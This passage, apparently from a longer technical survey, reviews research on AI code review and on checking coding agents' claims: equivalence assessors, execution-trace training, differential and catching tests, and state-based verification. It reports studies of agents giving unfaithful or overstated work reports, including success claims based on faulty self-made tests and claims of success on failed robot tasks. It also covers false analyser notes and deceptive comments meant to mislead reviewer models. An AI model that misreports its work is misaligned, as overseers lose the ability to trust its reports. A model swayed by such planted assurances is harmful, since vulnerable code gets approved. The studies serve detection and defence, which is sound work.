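Ugare and Chandra examined the errors that Opus still made on the 200 patches when it used the template. In some, it assumed what a function did without tracing its execution. In others, it noticed a difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would reveal it. Opus had mostly misread the evidence. More careful reasoning could have corrected these errors, as could one more search in cases where it had never opened the relevant file.

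The other errors Ugare and Chandra describe involved third-party libraries that were not installed on the agent's machine. The model could not read the libraries' source, so it guessed what their functions did from the names. Installing the libraries would have let it check these guesses, whereas a longer template would only have made it write them down more carefully. Ugare and Chandra don't say how many errors were of each kind, so we can't tell which remedy would help more.

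Careful tracing can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a separate test of questions about code, someone asked whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The model followed five functions, found a case in which the directory could be missing, and answered that the check was necessary. But the check was unnecessary because code further along already handled that case. A reviewer could make the same mistake with `check_access` by finding a caller that ignores the return value and missing a second check inside `send_file`.

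### Two predictions and a third verdict

The equivalence assessor built by Kachroo and colleagues has the model predict each program's behaviour separately. A model that sees two programs side by side may assume that they agree and adjust both explanations to fit. The assessor tries to prevent this in five steps:

1. Ordinary software maps the functions, calls, branches and movements of data in both programs, and matches the corresponding parts.
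2. The system turns the map into questions, such as whether both programs reject a zero denominator with the same error. A model investigates them and must cite the code that supports each answer.
3. A model proposes inputs that might make the programs differ, such as values just above and below a threshold.
4. Two separate model calls each receive one program and the same input. Each predicts the returned value, any error, and any effects on data or other systems, without seeing the other program or the other prediction.
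5. Ordinary software compares the predictions and applies fixed rules.

The rules, which no model can override, allow three verdicts. "Inequivalent" requires a supported contradiction in the code or a stable difference between the predictions, and it must not depend on an unknown fact about the environment. "Equivalent" requires an answer to every mandatory question, no contradiction and enough confidence. The verdict is "unclear" if something essential is missing, the evidence conflicts, or repeated predictions disagree.

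Separating the predictions doesn't make either of them correct. If the model predicting Django's patch 1 mistook `format` for the built-in function, it would wrongly predict `76`. The other model would correctly predict `76` for patch 2, and the software would find a match. The map of the code is partly meant to prevent such mistakes by recording which function a name refers to.

Kachroo and colleagues ran the assessor with Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,200 pairs of self-contained Python programs from EquiBench, a benchmark that labels each pair as equivalent or not. The assessor's verdict differed from the label for 230 pairs. Running the programs confirmed that the label was wrong for 216 of them, all from two of the three groups of pairs. In the third group, the verdict differed from the label for five pairs, and none of those labels was confirmed wrong.

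They then gave the assessor 331 patches that a coding agent had written and that had passed all their tests. The assessor flagged 109 as behaving differently from the official fix. For each flag, the researchers built an input from the assessor's reasoning and ran both versions. They confirmed 94 differences, failed to reproduce 14, and could not settle one. The unconfirmed differences had no visible effect, were offset by other code, or were in code that never ran.

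At least 28% of the patches therefore behaved differently from the official fix, although they had passed every test. Meta's definition would count all of them as equivalent to it. A difference is not necessarily a fault, since a patch may add something useful or handle an unspecified case in another sensible way. Still, this is a strong result for reading code, because the model's predictions led to real differences that the tests had missed.

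### What the confirmed cases leave unmeasured

Of the assessor's 109 flags, 94 were confirmed, a precision of 86%. Calculating its recall would also require knowing how many of the other 222 patches differed from the official fix, but Kachroo and colleagues did not run those patches to look for differences.

If 22 of the 222 really differed, the assessor would have found 94 of 116 differences, or 81%, but if 111 of them differed, it would have found 94 of 205, or 46%. Its precision would be 86% in both cases. The same problem affects the 216 corrected labels, because a label and the assessor can both be wrong about the same pair.

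Precision may be the more useful figure for a tool that suggests what to test, because it measures how often checking a flag turns up a real difference. Missed differences matter more when a reviewer's approval lets a change through. Their results table doesn't list the "unclear" verdicts separately, so it doesn't show how often a team using the assessor would have to look at a case itself. They also didn't test the assessor with parts removed, so the contribution of the separate predictions is unknown.

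### Training models on records of execution

Prediction might improve if models learned from records of running programs. Meta trained its Code World Model on such records, called traces. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that each trace lists the statements in the order they ran, with the values of the variables after each one. The model learns to predict the next statement and the resulting values.

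Models predict the behavior of short programs well. Chen, Bucur and colleagues report that adding Python traces to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the share of bugs it fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in software projects, stayed about the same (18.6% without the traces and 18.4% with them). Although fixing bugs is different from reviewing changes, the result suggests that better prediction on small functions may not carry over to work on a repository.

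Later projects train models differently. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) turns traces into plain-language explanations, then rewards the model for predicting outputs correctly. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict a program's state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function.

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to choose the one correct solution from two to five contest answers without running any of them. Long written reasoning helped the smallest models little, but the 14-billion-parameter model needed it to do well, especially when the wrong answers were nearly right. The model again has information that a reviewer lacks, because it knows that exactly one answer is correct.

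### Concurrency, timing and outside services

None of these studies shows that the high scores hold for programs whose results depend on the order of simultaneous operations, on how long something takes, or on another company's service. Several deliberately exclude such programs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues accepted only programs that gave the same result every time, and removed two Python programs whose outputs varied. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) left similar cases out of its training data by running each file three times and discarding it if the traces were empty or inconsistent, which removed about 75% of the files.

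The exclusions are reasonable because a test of exact prediction needs one correct answer. But a reviewer of concurrent code needs to know whether any possible order of events causes harm. In the concert ticket example, a model could correctly predict the sale of the last ticket to one buyer without checking what happens when two buyers request it at the same time.

*Mizzle* (2026) addresses this question more directly. It tests whether a model can prove that small parallel programs contain a memory race, a fault in which operations use the same memory in an uncontrolled order. The programs had between 4 and 44 lines. The researchers chose only programs known to contain a race, so the test can't measure how often a model would suspect a race in a program that has none.

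Predicting a program's output cannot reveal timing leaks. The safe and unsafe compiled versions of ML-KEM produced the same values, so a model could predict every value correctly and still miss the leak.

For outside services, Kachroo and colleagues' assessor relies on its stated environment assumptions and instructs the predicting models to report unknown behaviour instead of guessing. This helps when someone has noticed a fact is missing. But a model that shared the mistaken assumption behind Cloudflare's query would have reasoned correctly from that assumption and predicted a normal file.

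## What happens when a change arrives with claims about its effects?

A change's author may state effects that a reviewer model can't observe or predict. In the description of the `check_access` edit, the author wrote that callers would see no functional change and that all tests passed. Coding agents also write such descriptions, along with reports on their work. A reviewer with evidence against a false claim may catch it. Without such evidence, the reviewer has to rely on how often authors make accurate claims of this kind.

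### What could refute a claim

A reviewer can check some claims by reading the code. If the claim is that an edit "adds a null check" (a test that a value exists before the program uses it), the reviewer can look for that test in the diff. A reviewer that can read all the callers of `check_access` can also check the claim of "no functional change for callers". One caller that ignores the return value is enough to refute that claim, but confirming it requires examining every caller.

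Other claims are about what happens when the code runs. A reviewer model can read the tests and predict that they pass, but running them settles the question, provided the run uses the tests and the code version that the claim is about. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024), an early example, looked for a way to tell which model-written comments on Java code were accurate. A language model could not tell by itself, but running tests of the behavior the comments described was a reliable indicator. Current models might do better by reading alone.

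The remaining claims depend on records outside the code or on later events. Suppose a pull request deletes an endpoint that, according to the description, no customer uses. A customer's request to that endpoint in last month's access log would refute this. A log with no such requests would support the claim but not prove it, because a customer's program may call the endpoint only once a year, to prepare a tax return.

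| Claim | What could refute it | What a reviewer with only the diff and description can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Adds a null check" | The diff | Check it |
| "No functional change for callers" | The callers' code, or a run that includes them | Look for behaviour that callers might depend on |
| "All tests pass" | A run of the tests on this version | Predict the result for any tests in the diff |
| "The new query is twice as fast" | A timed run on realistic data | Judge whether it is plausible |
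| "No customer uses this endpoint" | Access logs, or a complaint after the change | Repeat it or doubt it |
| "The security team approved this design" | The team's records | Repeat it or doubt it |

Suppose two companies delete the same endpoint and describe the deletion in the same words. Nobody has called the endpoint for years at the first company, but a hospital's billing program calls it every night at the second. The reviewer model receives the same text from both, so its chance of repeating the claim ("this endpoint is unused, so removing it is safe") or doubting it ("please confirm that nobody uses this") is the same for both. Doubt is more useful because it may prompt someone to check the request log. The claim should lower the reviewer's estimate of the risk only to the extent that developers make it more often when it is true than when it is false.

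### Descriptions that contradict the diff

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' descriptions disagree with their code. The study covered 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular open-source projects. A program scored each one on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. For example, a description that mentions new tests loses points if no test file changed.

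By this measure, 406 of the pull requests (1.7%) had a strong mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The measure is rough. Two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand, and only 74% of those the program flagged were clearly mismatched. The program also missed 45% of the mismatched ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, it would contain about 550 mismatched pull requests, or 2.4%. They may not hold, because the researchers drew the 600 from set ranges of the score and used hand labels to choose the cut-off.

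Gong and colleagues also manually sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by type. The most common type, at 45.4%, was the phantom change, in which the description claims a change that the diff doesn't contain. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it had placeholder or generic text. The 432 include milder mismatches than the 406.

A phantom change should be easy to catch, since the reviewer has the diff. Among other checks, the paper recommends making sure the diff isn't empty, so some of these pull requests were probably unfinished. Projects accepted 28.3% of the strongly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent, though this doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the rejections.

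The score can't detect a false claim about behaviour. The description of the `check_access` edit, "No functional change for callers", would probably score well because it mentions no type of file and fits a short edit to one function. The 1.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often claims about effects are wrong.

### Reports that overstate the work

Work reports provide better evidence on that question because researchers can compare them with the record of what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports, at most one per session, from agent conversations that developers of public projects had agreed to share. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier messages, commands and results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support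 it, so an unfaithful claim can still be true.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The developers were early adopters working in public, so the rate may differ inside companies.

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or corrected after a user challenged them. They found eleven subtypes and grouped them into four categories. The shares below add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories.

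| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its work to a different branch from the one in the pull request |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented an untested guess about silent audio as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was running in production, based on a health check of an older version |

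These shares cover only errors that a user noticed, and users may notice some kinds more easily than others.

In most of the examples, the agent did real work and checked it. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The test supported only a claim about the plugin running alone, but the agent made a broader claim. In 56 of the 339 claims, an agent similarly treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked.

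A model can find many unfaithful claims if it has the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra looks for the four categories of error and gives evidence for each judgment. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims was 93.1% with the detector and 80.4% with the simple question.

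The detector's standard could be too strict. In one case, the detector flagged a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file. They also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's.

### Checks that the agent wrote for itself

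An agent may test its work honestly and still report a false success because it chose the wrong test. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. The researchers read all 45 runs in which Kimi K3, using a harness called openJiuwen, failed a task from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks. Thirty-five of these runs ended with a final report, and in all of them the agent stated that it had verified every requirement.

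The agents could not see the benchmark's tests, so they wrote their own. In one task, the agent designed a simulated game console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. It had no copy of the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the model's picture with the simulated hardware's. After real repairs had removed most of the differences, it compared frame 60 from the model with frame 40 from the hardware. These matched, and the agent reported a perfect picture. The benchmark's test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

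The harness usually prompted the model to check every requirement again before finishing, which may be why the reports all contained the same statement. On the console task, the model took seven more turns to check and used the same faulty comparison. In three other failed runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something outside its work, such as a defect in its own test. The benchmark later failed each of those runs on the point the agent had dismissed.

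The result comes from one model in one harness. It also covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often a report of full verification is false. But the agent passed 18 other tasks in the same set. If its reports on those included the same statement, a reviewer could learn very little from it about whether the work had succeeded.

### False assurances and false warnings

A reviewer may accept a false claim despite having the evidence against it. The main experiment in *Trusting the Tool* measured how often this happens. Liu and Gao took the claims from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some review systems give a model a static analyser's output to make the model more reliable.

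The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI performed 16,572 audits, although not every model audited every pair. In each audit, a model received one function, usually with notes from the analyser, and judged whether the function was vulnerable. For each risky operation, such as reading an array entry, the notes listed the checks that protected it and any protection that seemed to be missing.

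Liu and Gao then wrote false notes of two kinds:

- A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked. One such note stated that line 12 made sure an index was not negative, but line 12 read `return -1;`.
- A false warning stated that a patched function lacked the protection it had. (The paper calls this a false alarm, but it is a note given to the model and not the model's verdict.)

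Anyone could refute either kind by reading the function. The main comparison was between false and true notes about the same operations, so the presence of notes alone could not explain the results.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances made several models miss more vulnerable functions. On the main set of 187 pairs, deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Detection fell by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. No other configuration showed a significant drop, though detection by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested on only 29 of the vulnerable functions, fell by 14 points.

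False warnings did not significantly lower the accuracy of any configuration, and sometimes raised it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the patched functions with true notes and 79% with false warnings. A warning typically led the model to the relevant operation, where it found the check that was supposedly missing. An assurance gave it less reason to look. In its answers, the model disputed at least 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. Both figures come from a search for telltale phrases, which misses some disputes.

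Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances are harder to refute than false warnings, since refuting an assurance requires the model to establish that a check is absent. When they asked deepseek-chat only to check the claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. The model could therefore usually refute an assurance, but often failed to check it during an audit. Difficulty may still play some part, because on functions with several false claims, the model refuted all of them less often when they were assurances.

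Two features of the experiment may have made the assurances more harmful. The prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", so a model that relied on the notes was partly following instructions. Each false assurance also replaced a true note about what was missing, so some of the drop may come from losing a useful warning. For deepseek-chat, true notes about the relevant operations had raised detection of vulnerable functions by about six points compared with no notes, although that gain was not significant either.

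### The replication

A drop in detection is an imperfect measure of trust, because a model that flags nearly every function will find most vulnerabilities whatever the notes state. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, again compared with true notes:

```
asymmetry  =  increase in "safe" verdicts under false assurances
              − increase in "vulnerable" verdicts under false warnings
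```

A model that followed both kinds equally would score zero. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they could not use those results to test it fairly. They then wrote down the hypothesis and the planned analysis before running seven new models.

On average, false assurances raised the new models' rate of "safe" verdicts by 11 points, and false warnings lowered their rate of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions and responded to neither kind of note. This result is much stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, although no outside party recorded the date of the plan.

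The size of the effect varied between samples, even for the same model. False assurances seemed not to affect qwen-plus on the main set, but they lowered its detection by 11 points on 300 new pairs. On the new pairs, deepseek-chat's detection fell by six points, which was not significant.

### Instructions and separate checks

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to check the notes. Liu and Gao tried several versions of this:

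- Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on 192 other pairs, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.
- Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note gave a smaller gain that was not significant.
- Printing the cited line beside the note did not help, even though the line contradicted the note.
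- Removing all assurances did not help against false ones, and cost 10 points of detection when the notes were true.

The first result shows a general risk in prompt engineering. The researchers picked the best of four prompts using the same functions they used to measure its success, so part of that success was luck.

Checking the claims in a separate call before the audit worked better. The first call receives the function and the notes, but is not asked whether the function is vulnerable. It marks each claim in the notes as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line of code that decides it. The auditing call then receives the confirmed claims, the unclear claims labelled as unconfirmed by the code, and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts.

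Liu and Gao chose this method on one set of functions and then tested it once on 300 new pairs. Deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus's detection rose by six points under false assurances and fell by five points with true notes, but neither change was significant. In the earlier trials, deleting the refuted claims without mentioning them gave about half the gain of listing them, so the explicit contradiction seems to matter.

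The method therefore helped one of two models. The tests also covered only single functions of limited length, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

### Studies that find weaker or mixed effects

Liu and Gao cite experiments in which deliberately misleading text hid real vulnerabilities from reviewer models. However, Thornton (2026), in *Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers*, found that deceptive comments inside the code had no significant effect on how well frontier models detected vulnerabilities. The study tested comments ranging from harmless to deliberately deceptive on a benchmark of 100 code samples.

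Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same code with different text around it and found that the text's effect depended on both the model and the wording. They varied the stated author of the code, the wording of the task, and the conclusion of an earlier analysis, using a reassuring and an alarming version of each. The table shows results for five of the models on C and C++ functions. Each figure is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged with the alarming version minus the share it flagged with the reassuring one, in percentage points.

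| Model | Junior developer or senior security engineer | Cost of missed flaws or of needless delays | Marked "vulnerable" or "safe" | Failed or passed security checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 18 | 35 | 41 | 20 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 30 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

The last two columns are the most relevant to claims that arrive with a change, because an earlier verdict is a claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it had marked the code safe. GPT 5.2 flagged fewer functions when told that they were vulnerable. Mistral Small 3 also flagged fewer when an explicit verdict said the code was vulnerable, but not when the code had failed a check.

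The alarming versions did not make the models better at finding flaws. They raised false alarms on patched functions by almost exactly as much as they raised detection. A model that flagged more functions sometimes invented the reason, too. When Shahriar and colleagues told GPT 5.2 that a senior security engineer had written the code, it newly flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had called safe with neutral text and with the junior developer's name. It identified the real vulnerability in two of the nine and was clearly wrong about five. (The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have made the reasoning worse.)

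The kind of claim may explain why general warnings led to false alarms in one study while specific warnings did not in the other. "This code was marked vulnerable" doesn't point to a line the model could inspect, so it can only make the model more or less likely to report a vulnerability. Liu and Gao's warnings named a particular operation, and models that looked there could find the check.

The source of the claim may also matter. A programmer's comment is backed only by its author's word, while the analyser's notes came with a statement that they were exact. The models also differ, since Thornton's result is for frontier models, whereas most of Liu and Gao's models ran without extended reasoning and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's response to an earlier verdict suggests that using a model from a well-known developer doesn't guarantee a good result.

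The difficulty of the flaws is another possible reason. Shahriar and colleagues found that the author's reputation had about twice as much effect on the review of flaws that take several steps of reasoning as on the review of flaws with a recognisable pattern. A benchmark with mostly recognisable flaws would therefore show a smaller effect. Finally, 100 samples may be too few to detect a drop of a few points. None of the three studies separates these explanations. Thornton's result is good reason not to assume that every false comment will fool a strong model, but it doesn't show that false claims in general are harmless.

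### Claims that a separate check can't settle

Checking claims in a separate call works only if the available evidence can refute them. Liu and Gao ensured this by writing false notes that the function's code contradicted. Evidence that could refute a real claim is often missing. If the checking call receives only the `check_access` diff, it should mark "no functional change for callers" as unclear. If it also receives `export.py`, it can refute the claim. It should mark "no customer uses this endpoint" as unclear even if it receives the whole repository.

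A full record of the agent's work can leave the same gap. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had admitted or corrected, but could not classify 56 of them because the records did not show what state the work was in at the time. When they tested the detector, they also left out claims they could not settle from the records, so its 87% detection rate doesn't apply to those claims.

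Checking may even make an unsupported claim more convincing. In the two-call method, the auditing model's prompt includes a statement that a separate step has checked every claim. Yet when deepseek-chat's only task was to check claims, it wrongly confirmed 10% of the false assurances, even though it had the code that contradicted them. The risk may be greater when the evidence is missing, since Zhu and Pu found that several models named a single cause of failure when the records could not identify one. A checking model that makes the same mistake might search the repository for calls to the endpoint, find none, and mark the claim as confirmed, even though the search could not cover the hospital's billing program, which isn't in the repository.

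A more careful checker would mark the claim as unclear and name a record that might refute it, such as a year of access logs. Someone who can read the logs would then have to check them.

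## Does observing the change in operation close the gap?

Some claims that a checker has to mark as unclear become easy to settle once someone runs the code. To test "no functional change for callers", a reviewer can run the program with and without the edit to `check_access`, give both versions the same inputs, and compare what happens. Programmers call this differential testing. At the two companies with the same edit, a stranger's request would produce these results:

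| Test | Before the edit | After it, first company | After it, second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call `check_access` directly | `AccessDenied` | `False` | `False` |
| Ask to export the document | `AccessDenied` | Document sent | Request refused |

The export test gives different results at the two companies, so a reviewer can use it to find out whether documents leak, which the diff didn't show. The direct call shows that behaviour has changed, but it gives the same result at both companies, so a reviewer who ran only that test still wouldn't know about the leak. Running the code exposes a hidden effect only if the test triggers the effect and records it.

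Someone must also decide whether the author wanted each difference, since most changes are supposed to alter what a program does.

### Asking whether a difference was intended

Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, automated both steps for pull requests to Python projects. His tool, Testora, works as follows:

1. A model reads the diff and the names of the changed functions, and writes up to 40 short programs that use them. Half cover normal use and half cover unusual cases.
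2. Testora builds the project with and without the pull request, in separate containers (isolated environments), and runs each program on both versions.
3. It compares everything the programs print, including errors. It discards differences that disappear on a second run and cases where both versions fail.
4. A model receives each remaining difference together with the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It judges whether the difference is more than cosmetic, whether chance could explain it, whether the program used only public functions and legal inputs, and whether the author intended the result.

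A pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, was meant to make a function that estimates entropy support more kinds of array. For the same 14 numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it. The developers had merged the change without noticing the difference.

Across four popular libraries, Testora found 19 regressions (faults that a change introduces into working code) and 11 changes that accidentally fixed a bug. Pradel reported the 13 regressions that were still present, and developers confirmed 10 of them.

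In a separate test on 1,274 merged pull requests, Testora skipped 749, including any that changed only documentation and any that changed more than three source files. It found a difference in 100 of the other 525, but in none of the 160 from Keras, a machine-learning library. Either those changes preserved behaviour or the tests missed the differences. On average, only 14 of the 27 tests for each Keras pull request ran any of the changed lines.

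Judging intent was harder. Of the 164 differences Pradel labelled by hand, 25 were unintended. The model caught 60% of these, and 58% of its flags were correct. When he asked it only whether each difference was intended, it caught 91%, but only 24% of its flags were correct. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current one might do much better.

A better model would still judge the change against the author's description. If the description of the `check_access` edit claims no functional change, any difference in behavior counts against the edit. If the author had written "return False instead of raising an error", the direct call's result would look intended at both companies. A malicious author could use this to pass off a harmful difference as the purpose of the change.

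### Tests that are meant to fail

Meta asks the change's author directly. Its system generates what *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls catching tests. In the form Meta uses, these pass on the old version and fail on the changed one. Ordinary generated tests pass when a model writes them and guard against later mistakes.

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, compared two ways of producing catching tests. One treats the change as if it were a bug and asks a model for tests that tell it apart from the old version. The other starts from the change's purpose:

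1. A model infers the purpose from the code, title and summary, and lists ways in which an attempt to achieve it could go wrong.
2. For each risk, it writes a faulty version of the old program.
3. It generates tests that pass on the old program and fail on the faulty version.
4. The system runs those tests on the real change and keeps any that fail.

They compared both methods with several kinds of ordinary test, for a total of 22,126 tests.

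| Method | Tests | Share that passed before the change and failed after it | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers from ordinary test generation | 13,001 | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Ordinary tests | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Ordinary tests that had to cover untested code | 1,440 | 0.9% | Not reported |
| Ordinary tests aimed at invented bugs | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Treating the change as a bug | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
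| Starting from purpose and risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Becker and colleagues report that their two methods had about a fourfold advantage over ordinary tests that had to cover untested code or aimed at invented bugs. The advantage was about twofold over ordinary tests with no such requirement.

Most of the failing tests did not reveal a fault. Engineers studied 600 cases by hand and found that many of the tests were themselves wrong. For example, a test might imitate another service incorrectly or require the program to call a function a certain number of times. Models and fixed rules then scored the failures, and discarding those the models scored lowest cut the human work by about 70%.

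In September and October 2025, the team messaged 41 engineers about the most promising failures. Each message described the changed behaviour and asked whether the engineer expected it, which took a few minutes at most to answer if the change was intended. Eight of the failures turned out to be real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production. (One passage gives the total as seven, but the published rate of 19.5% fits eight out of 41.)

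These catches are useful, especially since the engineers hadn't noticed the faults. But people chose which failures to ask about, so the rate among all failing tests was probably much lower. The study also doesn't show how many faults the tests missed. Even the best method produced a failing test for fewer than one in twelve of the changes it tested.

### Confirming a suspected flaw

Running the code can also confirm a flaw that a reviewer already suspects. A proof of concept is a program or series of requests that exploits the flaw, for example by logging in as one customer and downloading another's document.

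Theori, the company that had AI agents build 28 applications, used this method on its scan results. According to Help Net Security, the scans returned 8,827 detections, and 434 findings (about 5%) remained after Theori merged the duplicates and built proofs of concept for the rest. These figures don't show how many detections were false alarms, because the article doesn't give the number of duplicates and a flaw that Theori couldn't exploit may still be real. Theori sells this kind of testing and supplied the figures itself.

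Proofs of concept work well for access-control flaws, because it is usually obvious when a stranger has received a document. One common kind, which lets users reach data they have no right to see, made up 11% of the findings in Theori's small applications and 28% in a rewritten content management system. In a large program, the same ownership rule has to hold at hundreds of endpoints, and models tended to miss a few.

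A successful exploit is strong evidence of a flaw in the application as the tester ran it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence of safety because another tester might have succeeded.

### Checking the machine instead of the agent's report

When an agent has already acted, a reviewer can inspect the result instead of relying on the agent's account. For example, an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and the database will show whether it did.

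In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes automatic checks for agents' work. If comparing the state before and after the work can settle a requirement, the checks rely on that comparison. They use the agent's messages only for things the state can't show. If no available evidence can settle a requirement, the check must mark it as unchecked instead of inventing a criterion.

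On all four benchmarks with official tests, the resulting checks agreed with the official verdicts better than checks from seven rival systems did, but they were still often wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.47 on command-line tasks.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar check on 108 long desktop tasks involving files, calendars and other office work. When the agent says it has finished, a separate model call receives the task's wording and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing. If it rejects the result, the agent can try again, up to a total of three rounds.

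In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A downloaded file contained all 14, but the check opened the calendar's own storage and found only eight. Over the whole benchmark, 105 tasks reached the check, with these final verdicts:

| Final verdict | Fully correct results | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

Eight of the nine rejections were right. But 29% of the 96 results that passed were fully correct, compared with 28% of all 105 results, so a pass barely raised the likelihood that a result was fully correct.

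The check was more useful for prompting repairs. It sent 28 tasks back to the agent, and six ended up fully correct. Without the check, the rate of full success on the benchmark fell from 26.9% to 23.1%.

The check was good at finding missing files, unsaved edits and results saved in the wrong place, but it often missed wrong values because it used the same sources as the agent and tended to interpret them the same way. Only 14 of the 68 wrong passes involved faults that a check for missing or misplaced output could have caught. Hiding the agent's account kept the check from relying on it, but the check could still make the same mistake as the agent.

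### Correct observations and wrong conclusions

A test may also run at the wrong moment. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair faults in running business and chat applications. To find out whether an agent could pass their grading with a false report, the researchers built an impossible version of one task, in which a process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once per second.

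In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write, which succeeded shortly before the fault returned. In all 17 runs of the normal task, the agent made a lasting repair and reported it correctly.

Fu and colleagues treat the experiment as evidence about their grading, which rejected all 11 false reports, not about the agents. The setup was artificial, so 11 in 17 is not an estimate of how often agents make this mistake. But the experiment shows how an agent can report a real observation and still be wrong about whether the system works.

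The grading caught these reports because it continues after the agent finishes. It keeps traffic flowing for three more minutes and restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. In 782 of the benchmark's 3,000 ordinary runs, the repair was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.

Watching for longer doesn't help if the model ignores what it sees. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that control robot arms, for example to build a toy house from a picture. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed success in 82.1% of the simulated runs it failed, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%.

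The evidence of failure was often in the agent's input. For 23 of the 30 tasks, the researchers gave a new model call only the last camera images the agent had received and had it judge the result. This judge recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent, but without the history of the run. The agents made most of the false claims without a final look at the scene.

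In a smaller test, telling the agent whether each grasp and placement had succeeded helped only a little. The agent claimed success in 81.2% of failed runs, down from 87.5%, and the success rate did not change. An agent could place each object as it intended and still not complete the task.

Robot tasks are quite different from code review, so these rates may not carry over. Still, it would be just as easy to give a test's output to a new model call that hasn't seen the earlier work.

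### What a test can miss

Tests cover a limited number of inputs. Suppose that a reviewer draws n inputs at random from real use, and that the old and new versions differ on a share p of all such inputs. The probability that the reviewer sees no difference is:

```
(1 − p)^n
```

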